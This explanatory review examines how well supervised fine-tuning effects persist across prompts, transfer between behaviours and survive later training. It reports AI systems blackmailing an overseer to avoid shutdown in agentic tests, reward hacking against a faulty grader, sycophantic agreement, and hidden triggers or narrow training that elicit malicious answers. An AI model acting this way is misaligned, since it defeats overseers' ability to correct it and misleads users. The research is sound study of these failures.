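# How durable supervised fine-tuning is across contexts, and how far its effects transfer between kinds of behaviour

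## What supervised fine-tuning does, and three senses in which its effects can last

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training of a language model on example answers, which makes the model more likely to give similar answers. Developers use it to turn a model that only continues text into an assistant, and then to teach the assistant a skill, a tone or a rule about what to refuse. How well these effects hold across contexts is disputed. A common view is that SFT is brittle, meaning that it works on prompts like those in training, helps little elsewhere and damages the model's earlier abilities. Some experiments have found the opposite problem, in which training on a narrow subject changes the model's behaviour far outside that subject.

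### From continuing text to answering questions

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. During pretraining, a developer adjusts the model's billions of parameters, or weights, until it predicts the next token well across a vast body of mostly web text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through the later stages of training, answers in two sentences and stops.

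SFT is usually the first of those later stages. It uses a fixed format called the chat template, in which special tokens divide a conversation into messages and label each one with a role, such as system, user or assistant. The system message, or system prompt, contains standing instructions and comes before the user's first message. It may give the date or tell the model to talk like a pirate. The template ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model predicts tokens from there. Because the system prompt is just text at the start of the input, it doesn't change the weights, and the model follows it to the extent that training has made following it the likely continuation.

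### The loss, and what one step does

For a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, SFT lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to the answer's $t$-th token, given the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. If an answer has two tokens, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the loss is 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08, in natural logarithms. If both probabilities were 1, the loss would be zero. As Lambert points out, the loss is the same as in pretraining, except that the sum leaves out the prompt's tokens, so that the model learns to write answers without learning to write users' questions. SFT also takes smaller steps than pretraining. For the open model OLMo 2, the peak learning rate, which sets the size of a step, was 3 × 10⁻⁴ in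 pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT.

In one gradient step, the training program calculates whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss on a small batch of examples, then shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. This makes the tokens in the examples more probable and the alternatives at the same positions less probable. The effect is strong where the model had given the example's token a low probability and almost zero where that probability was already close to 1.

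The same parameters serve every prompt, though, so a step taken for one prompt also moves the answers to others. Ren and Sutherland wrote this effect down in 2024, and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse too much, makes use of their result. After a step of size $\eta$ on the example $(x, y)$, the log probabilities for some other prompt $x'$ change by roughly

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\, \mathcal{A}(x')\, \mathcal{K}(x', x)\, \mathcal{G}(x, y)$$

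$\mathcal{G}$ is the model's error on the training example, and $\mathcal{A}$ depends on its current prediction for $x'$. The middle term, $\mathcal{K}$, measures how far the network's outputs on the two prompts depend on the same parameters in the same way. A training step barely changes the output on $x'$ when $\mathcal{K}$ is near zero and changes it more when $\mathcal{K}$ is large, whether or not the change is intended. The approximation covers a single small step and a single predicted token. $\mathcal{K}$ itself changes over thousands of steps, so the formula explains why behaviour spreads but is a poor guide to how far it will have spread by the end of training.

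### Training all the weights or a small addition

A developer can let each step change every weight in the network, which is full-parameter fine-tuning, or freeze the network and train a small addition to it. The usual form of the addition is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A network's weights sit in large matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix $W$ as it is and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, beside it, so that the network computes with

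$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

where $\gamma$ is a fixed scaling factor. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, $B$ is 4,096 by 16 and $A$ is 16 by 4,096, about 131,000 numbers between them, or less than one per cent. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model.

Much of the research on durability uses LoRA because it needs less compute and memory, which raises the question of whether the findings would hold for full-parameter training. The two methods often learn about equally well. *LoRA Without Regret*, from Thinking Machines, found no difference on small and medium-sized SFT datasets, provided that LoRA was applied to all the layers and used a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning. LoRA fell behind once the dataset exceeded what the added matrices could hold. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*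 (2026) reviews less favourable results, including the finding by Biderman and colleagues (2024) that LoRA at ranks 16 and 64 trailed full fine-tuning on code and mathematics with Llama-2-7B.

Biderman and colleagues also concluded that LoRA forgets less, but the evidence for this has become less clear. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reproduces their result when each method runs only at the learning rate that is best for learning. When its experiments vary the learning rate, full fine-tuning at a lower rate also learns less and forgets less, and some fully fine-tuned checkpoint always beats LoRA on both counts. That comparison uses the same optimiser as pretraining, which many fine-tuning runs will not do. Still, if a study compares the two methods at one learning rate each, the difference it finds is partly due to the choice of learning rates.

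### Imitation and reward

The main alternative to SFT is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own answers and a reward scores them. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, set the two losses side by side:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\beta}[\log \pi(y \mid x)]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RL}} = -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi}[A(x, y) \log \pi(y \mid x)]$$

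Both average over prompts from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$. In SFT, the answers come from $\pi_\beta$, a fixed outside source such as a human writer or another model. In RL, they come from $\pi$, the model in training, and each is weighted by $A(x, y)$, its reward relative to other answers to the same prompt. An answer that scores below the others gets a negative weight, and the update makes it less likely. SFT has no negative weights, but it provides far more information per example. Thinking Machines estimates that the information in an SFT example is proportional to its number of tokens, while an RL answer of any length provides roughly one score. The model therefore learns an SFT example's phrasing, length and manner of reasoning along with the point the developer meant to teach.

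On-policy data are answers sampled from the current version of the model in training, while off-model data are answers that a different model wrote. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) uses the second term because, in some of its experiments, the model in training rewrote another model's answers and then trained on the rewrites. These rewrites are off-policy by the usual definition, but their wording is the model's own, and training on them did less damage to the model's abilities.

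To say how far training has moved a model, researchers mostly use the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two models agree everywhere, and otherwise its value can depend on which model comes first. If a base model refuses a certain request half the time and a fine-tuned version refuses it nine times in ten, the divergence is 0.51 with the base model first and 0.37 with the fine-tuned model first. With the base model first, it grows large when the fine-tuned model almost never does something the base model often did. With the fine-tuned model first, it grows large when the fine-tuned model often does something the base model almost never did. Shenfeld and colleagues put the base model first and average over prompts from the new task.

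### Three questions about the result

A hypothetical example helps distinguish the ways in which the effects of SFT can last or fail to last. A company trains a model on several thousand chats in which a user asks for something dangerous and the assistant declines. The model now refuses reliably in new chats of the same kind.

The company then gives the model a terminal and an email account and sets it a long job that includes breaking into a supplier's server. This is an agentic setting, one in which the model takes a series of actions with tools instead of only answering. Whether it still refuses is a question of *persistence across contexts*, which is how far a trained behaviour still appears when the prompt, format or setting differs from training. Next someone asks the model whether it ran a set of checks that it skipped. None of the training chats involved honesty, so if the model has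 become more or less truthful, that is *transfer between kinds*, the effect that training on one kind of task or conduct has on another kind. Some months later a customer fine-tunes the model on harmless accounting exercises, and it begins to grant requests it used to decline. This is a failure of *survival of later training*, and such erosion by unrelated training is called wash-out.

These outcomes can occur in any combination. A model might refuse under every prompt and with every tool, but stop refusing after brief fine-tuning on accounting data. Another might keep refusing in chat after any amount of later training, but never refuse when it has access to a terminal. The boundary between persistence and transfer is not sharp, since declining to write a paragraph and declining to run a command could count as one behaviour in two settings or as two behaviours. Survival also applies to what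 the model learned before the refusal training, because that training may itself reduce abilities such as mathematics. A sharp loss of this kind is called catastrophic forgetting. De la Fuente and Conmy sort the goals of SFT projects along similar lines, with preserving abilities as a separate category.

Part of the invented case has a real counterpart at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all of the Claude 4 family's training against harmful conduct consisted of chats without tools. In fictional tests with tools, the model sometimes resorted to blackmail to avoid a shutdown, which the researchers now attribute largely to the lack of tool use in that training. They also found that a different set of chats, in which Claude advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, greatly improved conduct in the same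 tests. Evidently, the effects of chat-only training may or may not carry over to settings with tools.

### What the training data leave open

The outcome is hard to foresee from the data because different rules can fit the data equally well. The refusing model might have learned "always refuse dangerous requests" or "refuse dangerous requests when no tools are present". The training chats contain no tools, so both rules give the same answer with the same probability on every chat, and the loss is the same under both. New chats collected in the same way would not distinguish the rules either. Which rule the model learns therefore depends on what pretraining left in the weights, which prompts the network already treats alike, and chance details of the optimisation, such as the order of the examples.

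Machine-learning researchers call the general problem underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) defines a training pipeline as underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. The paper distinguishes this from a more familiar fault, in which the data favour the wrong rule. For instance, a skin-lesion classifier came to rely on surgical ink because doctors had inked the lesions they thought cancerous, so the ink did predict the label. The refusal chats, by contrast, contain no evidence for or against an exception for tools.

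Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, make the same diagnosis of training on examples of good conduct. They support it with two models that learned the same preferences about cheese but generalized them to different broader values, depending on an earlier stage of training. Kutasov and colleagues hypothesize that when safety training doesn't cover a situation well enough, the model falls back on what pretraining taught it to expect of an AI in that kind of story.

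Every finite dataset fits countless rules, including absurd ones such as "refuse except on Tuesdays", and there is no reason to expect a model to learn most of them. SFT can therefore persist very well despite underdetermination, but good results in chat are not enough to infer good results elsewhere. More varied data doesn't remove the problem. Adding chats with tools would rule out an exception for tools, but not one for requests that come up halfway through a long task.

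### What a sound test needs

If researchers cannot answer the question from the training data, they have to test the model on something else. Such a test is usually called "out of distribution", meaning unlike the training examples, but the term is not very informative unless they also say how the test differs. Li and colleagues do say. They fine-tuned on conversations of a single exchange and tested an email agent that may be about to be replaced. The test differs from the training conversations in three ways: it involves long stretches of tool use, the agent has to discover its opportunity to misbehave, and good behaviour means accepting its own replacement. This description is admirably specific, but because all three differences are present at once, a failure would not show which of them was responsible.

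A test also needs the untrained model as a baseline, under the same prompts. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, with no system prompt in the training data. When a system prompt told it to accept such requests, the fine-tuned model accepted 100% of them, but the untrained model already accepted 76.1%. When a system prompt told it to refuse, the fine-tuned model accepted 26.2% and the untrained model accepted none. The 26.2% is better evidence that the training persisted, because all of it is a difference from the baseline.

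Results can also depend on the random seed, which fixes such things as the order of the examples. D'Amour and colleagues found that models identical except for their seeds could match on held-out data and still diverge on tests that departed from the training domain. A result from a single run may therefore be particular to its seed. Lambert notes that developers train with several seeds to get the best final model, but a study of durability needs them to measure how far the runs differ. The number of seeds can vary even within one paper. Li and colleagues used four for their main comparison and one for their curves of how the effect changes with the amount of data. de la Fuente and Conmy used three for their small-scale experiments on how behaviour spreads and one for their comparison of how two models withstand later training, which they describe as "strong directional evidence rather than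 precise estimates".

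## Whether a trained behaviour persists when the prompt changes

The simplest change of context is a new system prompt, which replaces the standing instructions but leaves the user's question the same. Some behaviours trained under one system prompt appear under nearly every other, while others almost disappear without that prompt.

Even an explicit instruction may not remove a trained behaviour. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to accept harmful requests. When a prompt told it to refuse, it still accepted 26.2% of them, down from 100%. That prompt asked for a one-word reply, ACCEPT or REFUSE, so the figures measure how often the model replied ACCEPT, not how often it wrote harmful answers.

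### How goblins spread from one persona

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in a commercial product. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. OpenAI traced the habit to "Nerdy", a personality that users could select, which used a system prompt telling the model to be a playful and nerdy mentor. During RL, the developers had rewarded answers that suited this personality, and the reward unintentionally favoured mentions of creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" received higher rewards than answers to the same problems without those words.

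This reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt. But as creature words became more common with that prompt, they increased by nearly the same relative proportion without it, and OpenAI concluded that the style had transferred.

A similar relative increase can leave a large absolute difference. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so an average Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as an average response without that personality. If training raised the rate of a behaviour from 1% to 10% of answers with a prompt, and from 0.01% to 0.1% without it, both rates would have grown tenfold, but the behaviour would still be 100 times as common with the prompt.

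The goblin habit could also spread through training data. Developers reuse answers that a model wrote during RL as examples for SFT, and OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Reused answers may have contributed as much to those mentions as any direct transfer from one prompt to another.

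### Measuring the spread

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on each of four behaviours under 15 system prompts, producing 120 fine-tuned models. The behaviours were mentioning goblins, keeping mathematical reasoning short, telling users that their wrong answers were right (sycophancy), and writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem (reward hacking). The prompts ranged from "You are a helpful assistant" to instructions to play an angel, a merchant or a homunculus. For each behaviour, they used the same training examples under every prompt.

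The researchers then ran each model under its training prompt and under the others, and calculated what they call narrowness:

$$\Delta(s_{\mathrm{tr}}) = B(s_{\mathrm{tr}}) - \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} B(s)$$

Here $B(s)$ is how often the fine-tuned model shows the behaviour under system prompt $s$, $s_{\mathrm{tr}}$ is the training prompt, and $S$ is the set of other test prompts, excluding any that ask for the behaviour. In one set of goblin models, the rate was 63.8% under the training prompt and averaged 0.4% under the others. Narrowness was therefore 63.8 − 0.4 = 63.4 percentage points, and the habit hardly spread to other prompts. When Qwen3-4B learned the same habit under "You are a helpful assistant", the rates were 56.0% and 39.4%, so narrowness was 16.6 points.

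A low score doesn't always mean that training spread the behaviour widely. A model that failed to learn the behaviour would score zero, and so would one that already showed it under every prompt before training. The score is informative only alongside the two rates used to calculate it and, ideally, the untrained model's rates.

### The default persona

To explain the differences, Zhao and colleagues propose the Persona Hierarchy Model. They hypothesise that the default persona, the helpful assistant a chat model plays when not instructed to be anything else, influences the model's behaviour under every prompt, including prompts that evoke a more specific, or local, persona. On this account, if the training prompt evokes a persona close to the default, training changes the default persona that all prompts share, so the behaviour appears under every prompt. If the training prompt evokes a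 persona far from the default, training mostly changes that local persona, and the behaviour stays limited to the context where it was learned.

Testing this requires a way to measure how far a prompt is from the default. As a network processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. The researchers placed each system prompt in front of 10,000 passages of web text, recorded the hidden state at the last input token and averaged it over the passages. They treated the average as the prompt's persona vector. For a prompt with vector $u$ and the default with vector $v$, the cosine distance is

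$$d = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The distance is zero when the vectors point the same way and one when they are at right angles. The researchers averaged it over a band of middle layers and measured it before any fine-tuning, so they could use it as a prediction.

Narrowness rose with distance from the default persona, with an average correlation across the four behaviours of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. (The paper's abstract says narrowness rises with *similarity* to the default persona, but the definitions and results in the body use distance.) Distance therefore accounts for very roughly half of the variation in narrowness for Qwen and a third for Llama. Rank correlations, which use only the order of the prompts, were lower, at 0.60 and 0.47, so a few very distant prompts may account for part of the result. Zhao and colleagues present distance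 as a guide to which of several prompts will confine a behaviour more, and they don't claim that it predicts how far a given behaviour will spread.

Narrowness also depends heavily on the behaviour. Under a prompt that asks for a "nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor", it was 61.9 for goblins, 26.0 for sycophancy and 18.5 for reward hacking. The goblin figure is surprising because that prompt is the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. In this small-scale SFT experiment, goblins learned under the Nerdy prompt mostly stayed confined to that prompt. The prompt alone therefore doesn't explain what happened in ChatGPT, where the training was RL, the models were larger and the answers went back into later training data.

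The correlation also has a simpler explanation. According to Ren and Sutherland's formula, a training step changes the output more on prompts that the network processes similarly to the training prompt. A prompt far from the default may also be far from most other test prompts, in which case training under it would spread less even if the default had no special role. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers needed to look inside the models and change the distances.

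### Where the learned behaviour sits

Activation patching is a way to find which parts of a computation produce a behaviour. The researcher runs the fine-tuned model and, at one layer, replaces the hidden states at certain tokens with those from the model before fine-tuning, run on the same input. If the behaviour becomes rarer, the replaced hidden states were helping to produce it.

Zhao and colleagues patched either the tokens before the user's question, which include the system prompt, or the short marker that opens the assistant's turn after the question. This marker is identical under every system prompt. Patching the earlier tokens removed more of the behaviour in goblin and reward-hacking models whose behaviour stayed narrow, while patching the marker removed more where the behaviour had spread widely. In the model that learned reward hacking under "You are a helpful assistant", patching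 the marker at a single layer lowered the reward-hacking rate from 72% to 46%.

This is consistent with a shared component that works through the marker and a local one that works through the system prompt. Patching can't settle whether the shared component is a *persona*, because a general habit of answering in a certain way, with no character attached, could be in the same place. The marker also appears in a different explanation of why narrow training sometimes causes broad misbehaviour.

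### Moving a prompt closer to the default

The interventions are better evidence that closeness to the default is a cause. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained a model with no system prompt and then trained it again under a persona prompt. When both stages taught goblins, narrowness was 4.8, compared with 63.5 without the first stage.

Part of this fall is unsurprising, because the earlier stage alone had already produced goblins in 46.4% of answers under the other prompts. But the later stage then raised that figure by 21.6 points, to 68.0%. Without the earlier stage, the same training under a persona prompt produced goblins in only 0.4% of answers under other prompts, so the earlier stage had made new learning spread further. The effect also appeared when the two stages taught different things. Narrowness for sycophancy fell from 20.7 to 7.4 after goblin training. Since goblins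 have nothing to do with sycophancy, the most likely explanation is that the earlier training had changed how the network treated the prompts. Consistent with this, the persona vectors had moved closer to the default.

The researchers then deliberately reduced the distance between the playful-mentor prompt and the default. Using 8,000 passages of web text unrelated to the target behaviours, they trained the model under the mentor prompt to reproduce the answers it would give with no system prompt. This reduced the distance from 0.0221 to 0.0014. When they then taught the behaviours under the mentor prompt, narrowness was −0.1 for reward hacking and 5.6 for sycophancy, compared with 18.5 and 26.0 without this step.

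For goblins, however, narrowness only fell from 61.9 to 51.3. The persona account does not easily explain this, because the habit still appeared mostly under one prompt even though the distance had almost vanished. Aligning the mentor prompt with another persona, such as the angel, also generally reduced narrowness, but by less. A control that aligned two unrelated personas with each other left the mentor prompt's distance almost unchanged, yet narrowness still fell by 9 points for sycophancy and rose by 7.5 for reward hacking. Evidently, any extra training can shift narrowness by about this much. The reductions for sycophancy and reward hacking after alignment with the default are about twice as large, so closeness to the default probably does matter, but how much depends on the behaviour.

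### Keeping a behaviour under its own prompt

If training spreads a behaviour by changing the default persona, a developer might confine it by holding that persona still. Zhao and colleagues call their method persona-preserving regularisation. It adds a penalty to the usual SFT loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid s_0, x) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\big)\big]$$

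Here $\pi_0$ is the model before training, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $s_0$ is the default prompt. The KL divergence takes the original model as its first argument. It compares the two models only under the default prompt, so it does not directly constrain behaviour under the training prompt.

With this penalty, Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 61.0% of its answers under "You are a helpful assistant" and in 4.5% under other prompts, where ordinary training gave 39.4%. The penalty confined reward hacking in Llama-3.1-8B less completely, reducing the rate under other prompts from 87.1% to 24.5%. Replay (here, mixing in the original model's answers under the default prompt) worked about as well.

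A penalty under one prompt reduced the behaviour under many others, including prompts to play a noir detective or a journalist. Either a shared default persona or underspecification would explain this. Underspecification arises because examples that all have the same system prompt don't show whether the prompt matters. The penalty provides a contrast, so the model can learn to produce goblins only when the training prompt is present.

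An experiment with hidden triggers gives the persona account some further support. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to give risky financial advice under a system prompt that served as the trigger, then asked it general questions. When the trigger was a six-digit session number, the model gave harmful or malicious answers 57.1% of the time with the trigger and 48.8% without it. When the trigger described the model as a homunculus, the rates were 67.0% and 27.7%. The session number was a highly distinctive string, but it confined the behaviour much less than the character did. With the penalty, the rate without the trigger was below 5% for all four triggers tested.

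The most dramatic figures come from RL. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a faulty grader, which gave full marks if the model supplied its own test function and that function ran without error. After ordinary RL, the model exploited the fault in 42–55% of its answers, depending on the system prompt, including 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to. When training used a KL penalty with the model being trained as the first argument of the divergence, the rate was at most 0.2% under all four test prompts, and accuracy was about the same as after ordinary RL.

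The hacking disappeared under the training prompt as well, so this result, though useful, isn't an example of confinement. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged the exploit enough that the model rarely tried it, so there was little for the reward to reinforce. An ordinary KL penalty against the starting model also eliminated the hacking but kept less of the accuracy gain, with scores of 38.9–42.0% against 42.7–45.1%. The size of that difference is uncertain, because each method had three training runs and the standard deviations were one to four points. Inoculation prompting, which asks for the bad behaviour during training to make it rarer later, left hacking rates of 23–45%.

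### Cues other than the system prompt

All of these experiments define a context as a fixed system prompt, which makes narrowness easy to measure. In ordinary use, a context may also be a format, a topic or a turn of phrase. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether their account extends to such cases, and other experiments give reasons to doubt that it does.

Before the persona account was proposed, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, trained Llama-2-7b-chat on school mathematics using five templates (the fixed text around each question) and tested every trained model under all five. Mathematical ability often carried over between templates. A model trained with a plain chat template scored 33.4% under that template and 30.0% when the test added a safety prompt. Before this training, the model scored 6.5% with the safety prompt.

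The same training also made the model more willing to help with harmful requests, and this side effect depended much more on the template. When the safety prompt was present in both training and testing, harmful compliance rose from 0% to 18.1%. When Lyu and colleagues trained with the plain template and added the safety prompt only at test, it was 1.1%. They therefore recommend leaving the safety prompt out of fine-tuning and restoring it afterwards. The side effect depended more on the template partly because the safety prompt discourages harmful answers but not arithmetic. Still, the same training had two effects that transferred to different extents across the same pair of prompts, so the distance between the training prompt and the default can't explain the difference on its own.

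Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that a trained behaviour can depend on the topic of the prompt. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no malicious answers to the message "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7% of its answers were malicious when the message mentioned a fishing trip instead. They also fine-tuned models on ordinary chat data mixed with insecure computer code. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4.1 gave malicious answers to general questions 31.2% of the time when the system prompt asked for the reply as a Python string, and at most about 2% of the time without that prompt.

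These mixtures resemble the replay that Zhao and colleagues used to confine behaviours, and they suggest that replay has a limit. Harmless examples made the bad behaviour rare in general, but any prompt that resembled the harmful part of the data could still trigger it. A low average rate on unrelated test prompts would not reveal this.

A system prompt's resemblance to the training prompt can affect whether a trained behaviour appears, in ways that its distance from the default prompt doesn't capture. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Hitler's biography, all under the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They then asked the trained models for their name, keeping a formatting instruction from the training data. Most of the models almost never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but nearly always did with the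 training prompt. Many also did so with "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which shares most of its words with the training prompt but means the opposite. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never gave the name and others gave it 90% of the time, although the models differed only in their random seed. With a different training prompt, only close paraphrases brought the persona back. How much a behaviour carries over to a particular prompt seems to depend on how similar that prompt is to the training prompt, including in its wording, and partly on chance.

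Commercial models have similar quirks even without a special system prompt. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The paper argues that this happens because developers assemble training data from separate collections, each meant to teach one behaviour, and models learn to treat accidental features of each collection, such as its phrasing or formatting, as signals for when to use that behaviour.

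To look for more cases, Murray and colleagues built a program that generates prompts, keeps the features of those that cause a given fault and recombines them. When they searched for unjustified contradictions of the user, 52% of the final prompts caused the fault in Haiku 4.5 and 9% in Claude Opus 4.5. The program selects for failure, so these aren't rates in ordinary use. Small rephrasings of the prompts reduced the faults only slightly, which suggests they didn't depend much on exact wording. For Tülu 3, whose training data are public, the researchers traced many of the faults to patterns in the SFT examples. The model presumably remains the same helpful assistant throughout, so a theory about distance from the default persona explains little about why it contradicts one user and agrees with another.

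### Training with supporting text in the prompt

A prompt can also contain information that the model needs, such as a retrieved document. This creates a different persistence problem, because the model can learn to find the answer in the prompt instead of learning the subject. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, tested this by fine-tuning five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions in law, health, economics and psychology. Eight short statements preceded each question. None, four or all eight of them were about the question's subject and supported the correct answer, and the rest were about another subject.

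Each test prompt contained statements that supported the right answer, no statements, or statements that pointed to a wrong answer. Qwen3-4B's average accuracies were as follows.

| Training | Supporting text at test | No text at test | Misleading text at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.2% | 50.0% | 34.6% |
| Questions only | 81.3% | 55.8% | 40.0% |
| Eight irrelevant statements | 81.2% | 54.4% | 39.0% |
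| Eight relevant statements | 87.8% | 49.1% | 22.3% |

Compared with training with irrelevant statements, training with relevant ones raised accuracy by 6.6 points when the test prompt also supplied supporting text. It lowered accuracy by 5.3 points when the prompt supplied no text and by 16.7 when the text was misleading. Without text, the model did slightly worse than before training, so the training helped only when the prompt contained text. The accuracy gap between supporting and misleading text widened in all five models. Accuracy without text also fell in all five, though the 1.7-point drop in the 8-billion-parameter model was not statistically significant.

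Each of these comparisons used the same number of statements, so prompt length is not the cause. Uzunoglu and colleagues argue that when the context already contains the relevant facts, the model can lower its loss by using them directly, which reduces the pressure to store them in its weights. They checked this by training only some of the weights on the relevant statements. Attention layers move information between tokens, while feed-forward layers process each token separately and seem to hold much of a model's factual knowledge. Compared with training only the feed-forward layers of Qwen3-4B, training only the attention layers gave accuracy 2.2 points higher with supporting text, but 2.9 points lower with no text and 12 points lower with misleading text.

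## Whether training on conversations carries over to autonomous tool use

Training in good conduct has mostly consisted of conversations, in which a user asks something and the model writes an answer. A new system prompt keeps that format, but giving the model tools changes it. The training's value for agents therefore depends on how well its effects persist when the model acts instead of only answering.

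### From one answer to a series of actions

An agent is a language model connected to a program, called the scaffold, that carries out actions for it. The scaffold lists the available tools in the model's prompt. To use one, the model writes a tool call, a short structured text that names the tool and gives its inputs, such as the amount and recipient of a bank transfer. The scaffold executes the call, adds the result to the context and runs the model again, repeating this until the model finishes the task.

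During autonomous tool use, the model is still predicting tokens, but the text looks little like a chat. The instructions can be very long, and most of the context may come from tools rather than from a person. A tool call can also take effect before anyone has read it. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found that models able to process images refuse harmful requests less often when they use tools. It suggests that this happens because the request becomes less prominent as tool results accumulate, and because the model concentrates on describing those results.

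Opportunities for misconduct can also arise differently in autonomous tasks than in conversations. In a typical refusal example, the user makes a harmful request, whereas nobody asks for blackmail in Anthropic's blackmail test. The model handles a company's email and has the goal of serving American interests. It learns from the messages that the company is about to wipe it, and that Kyle, who is in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. The model has to work out for itself that it could use the affair to blackmail him.

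### A trained character in an email

Developers rarely publish their safety training data, which makes it hard to say how far an agentic test departs from it. Character training offers a cleaner case because the whole recipe is public. *Open Character Training* (2025) trained three small chat models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) to adopt eleven personas, such as sarcastic, poetic or loving. The researchers wrote a description of each character and then trained the models in two stages. The first was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The second was SFT on texts in which the model reflects on its own character.

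An experiment in May 2026 tested these models in a tool loop. For ten of the personas, each model answered 300 ordinary chat prompts and also worked through simulated tasks that ended with sending an email. A classifier trained to recognise the personas from chat answers then predicted the persona behind each answer and each email.

The score was macro-F1. For a single persona, F1 combines precision $P$, the share of texts given that label that deserve it, with recall $R$, the share of that persona's texts that the classifier finds:

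$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If 50 texts are sarcastic and the classifier labels 40 texts sarcastic, 30 of them correctly, its precision is 0.75 (30/40), its recall is 0.60 (30/50) and its F1 is 0.67. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each persona, so good results on a common or easy persona don't outweigh failures on the others. Random guessing among eleven labels would score about 0.09.

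Macro-F1 for the three models was between 0.86 and 0.94 on chat answers and between 0.29 and 0.55 on emails, so the character was much weaker in emails but still detectable. On emails, the original models scored about as well as guessing, DPO alone raised the scores to 0.18–0.26, and the SFT stage produced the rest of the gain.

An email is an unfamiliar format even without tools, so a follow-up removed the agentic material from the system prompt and asked the models to draft the email instead of sending it. Most of the drop came from the tool scaffolding and a smaller part from the email format. This also suggests that the drop wasn't mainly an error by the classifier, which was trained on chat and might be less accurate on emails. If it were, the drafted emails should have scored about as badly as the sent ones.

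The test still measures whether a model's style is recognisable, not how the model acts, and dropping sarcasm in a work email may be appropriate. All three models are also small. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that the same kind of character training began to change what a model internally treats as true only in the larger model it examined, so a character might carry over further into tool use in bigger models.

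Some trained preferences do carry over to tool calls. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 9 to 31 billion parameters to be moderately risk-averse. They used on-policy distillation rather than SFT. In this method, the model being trained writes its own answers, and a frozen copy with a description of the character in its system prompt supplies the target probabilities. The training prompts were open-ended decisions, without lists of options and their numerical odds.

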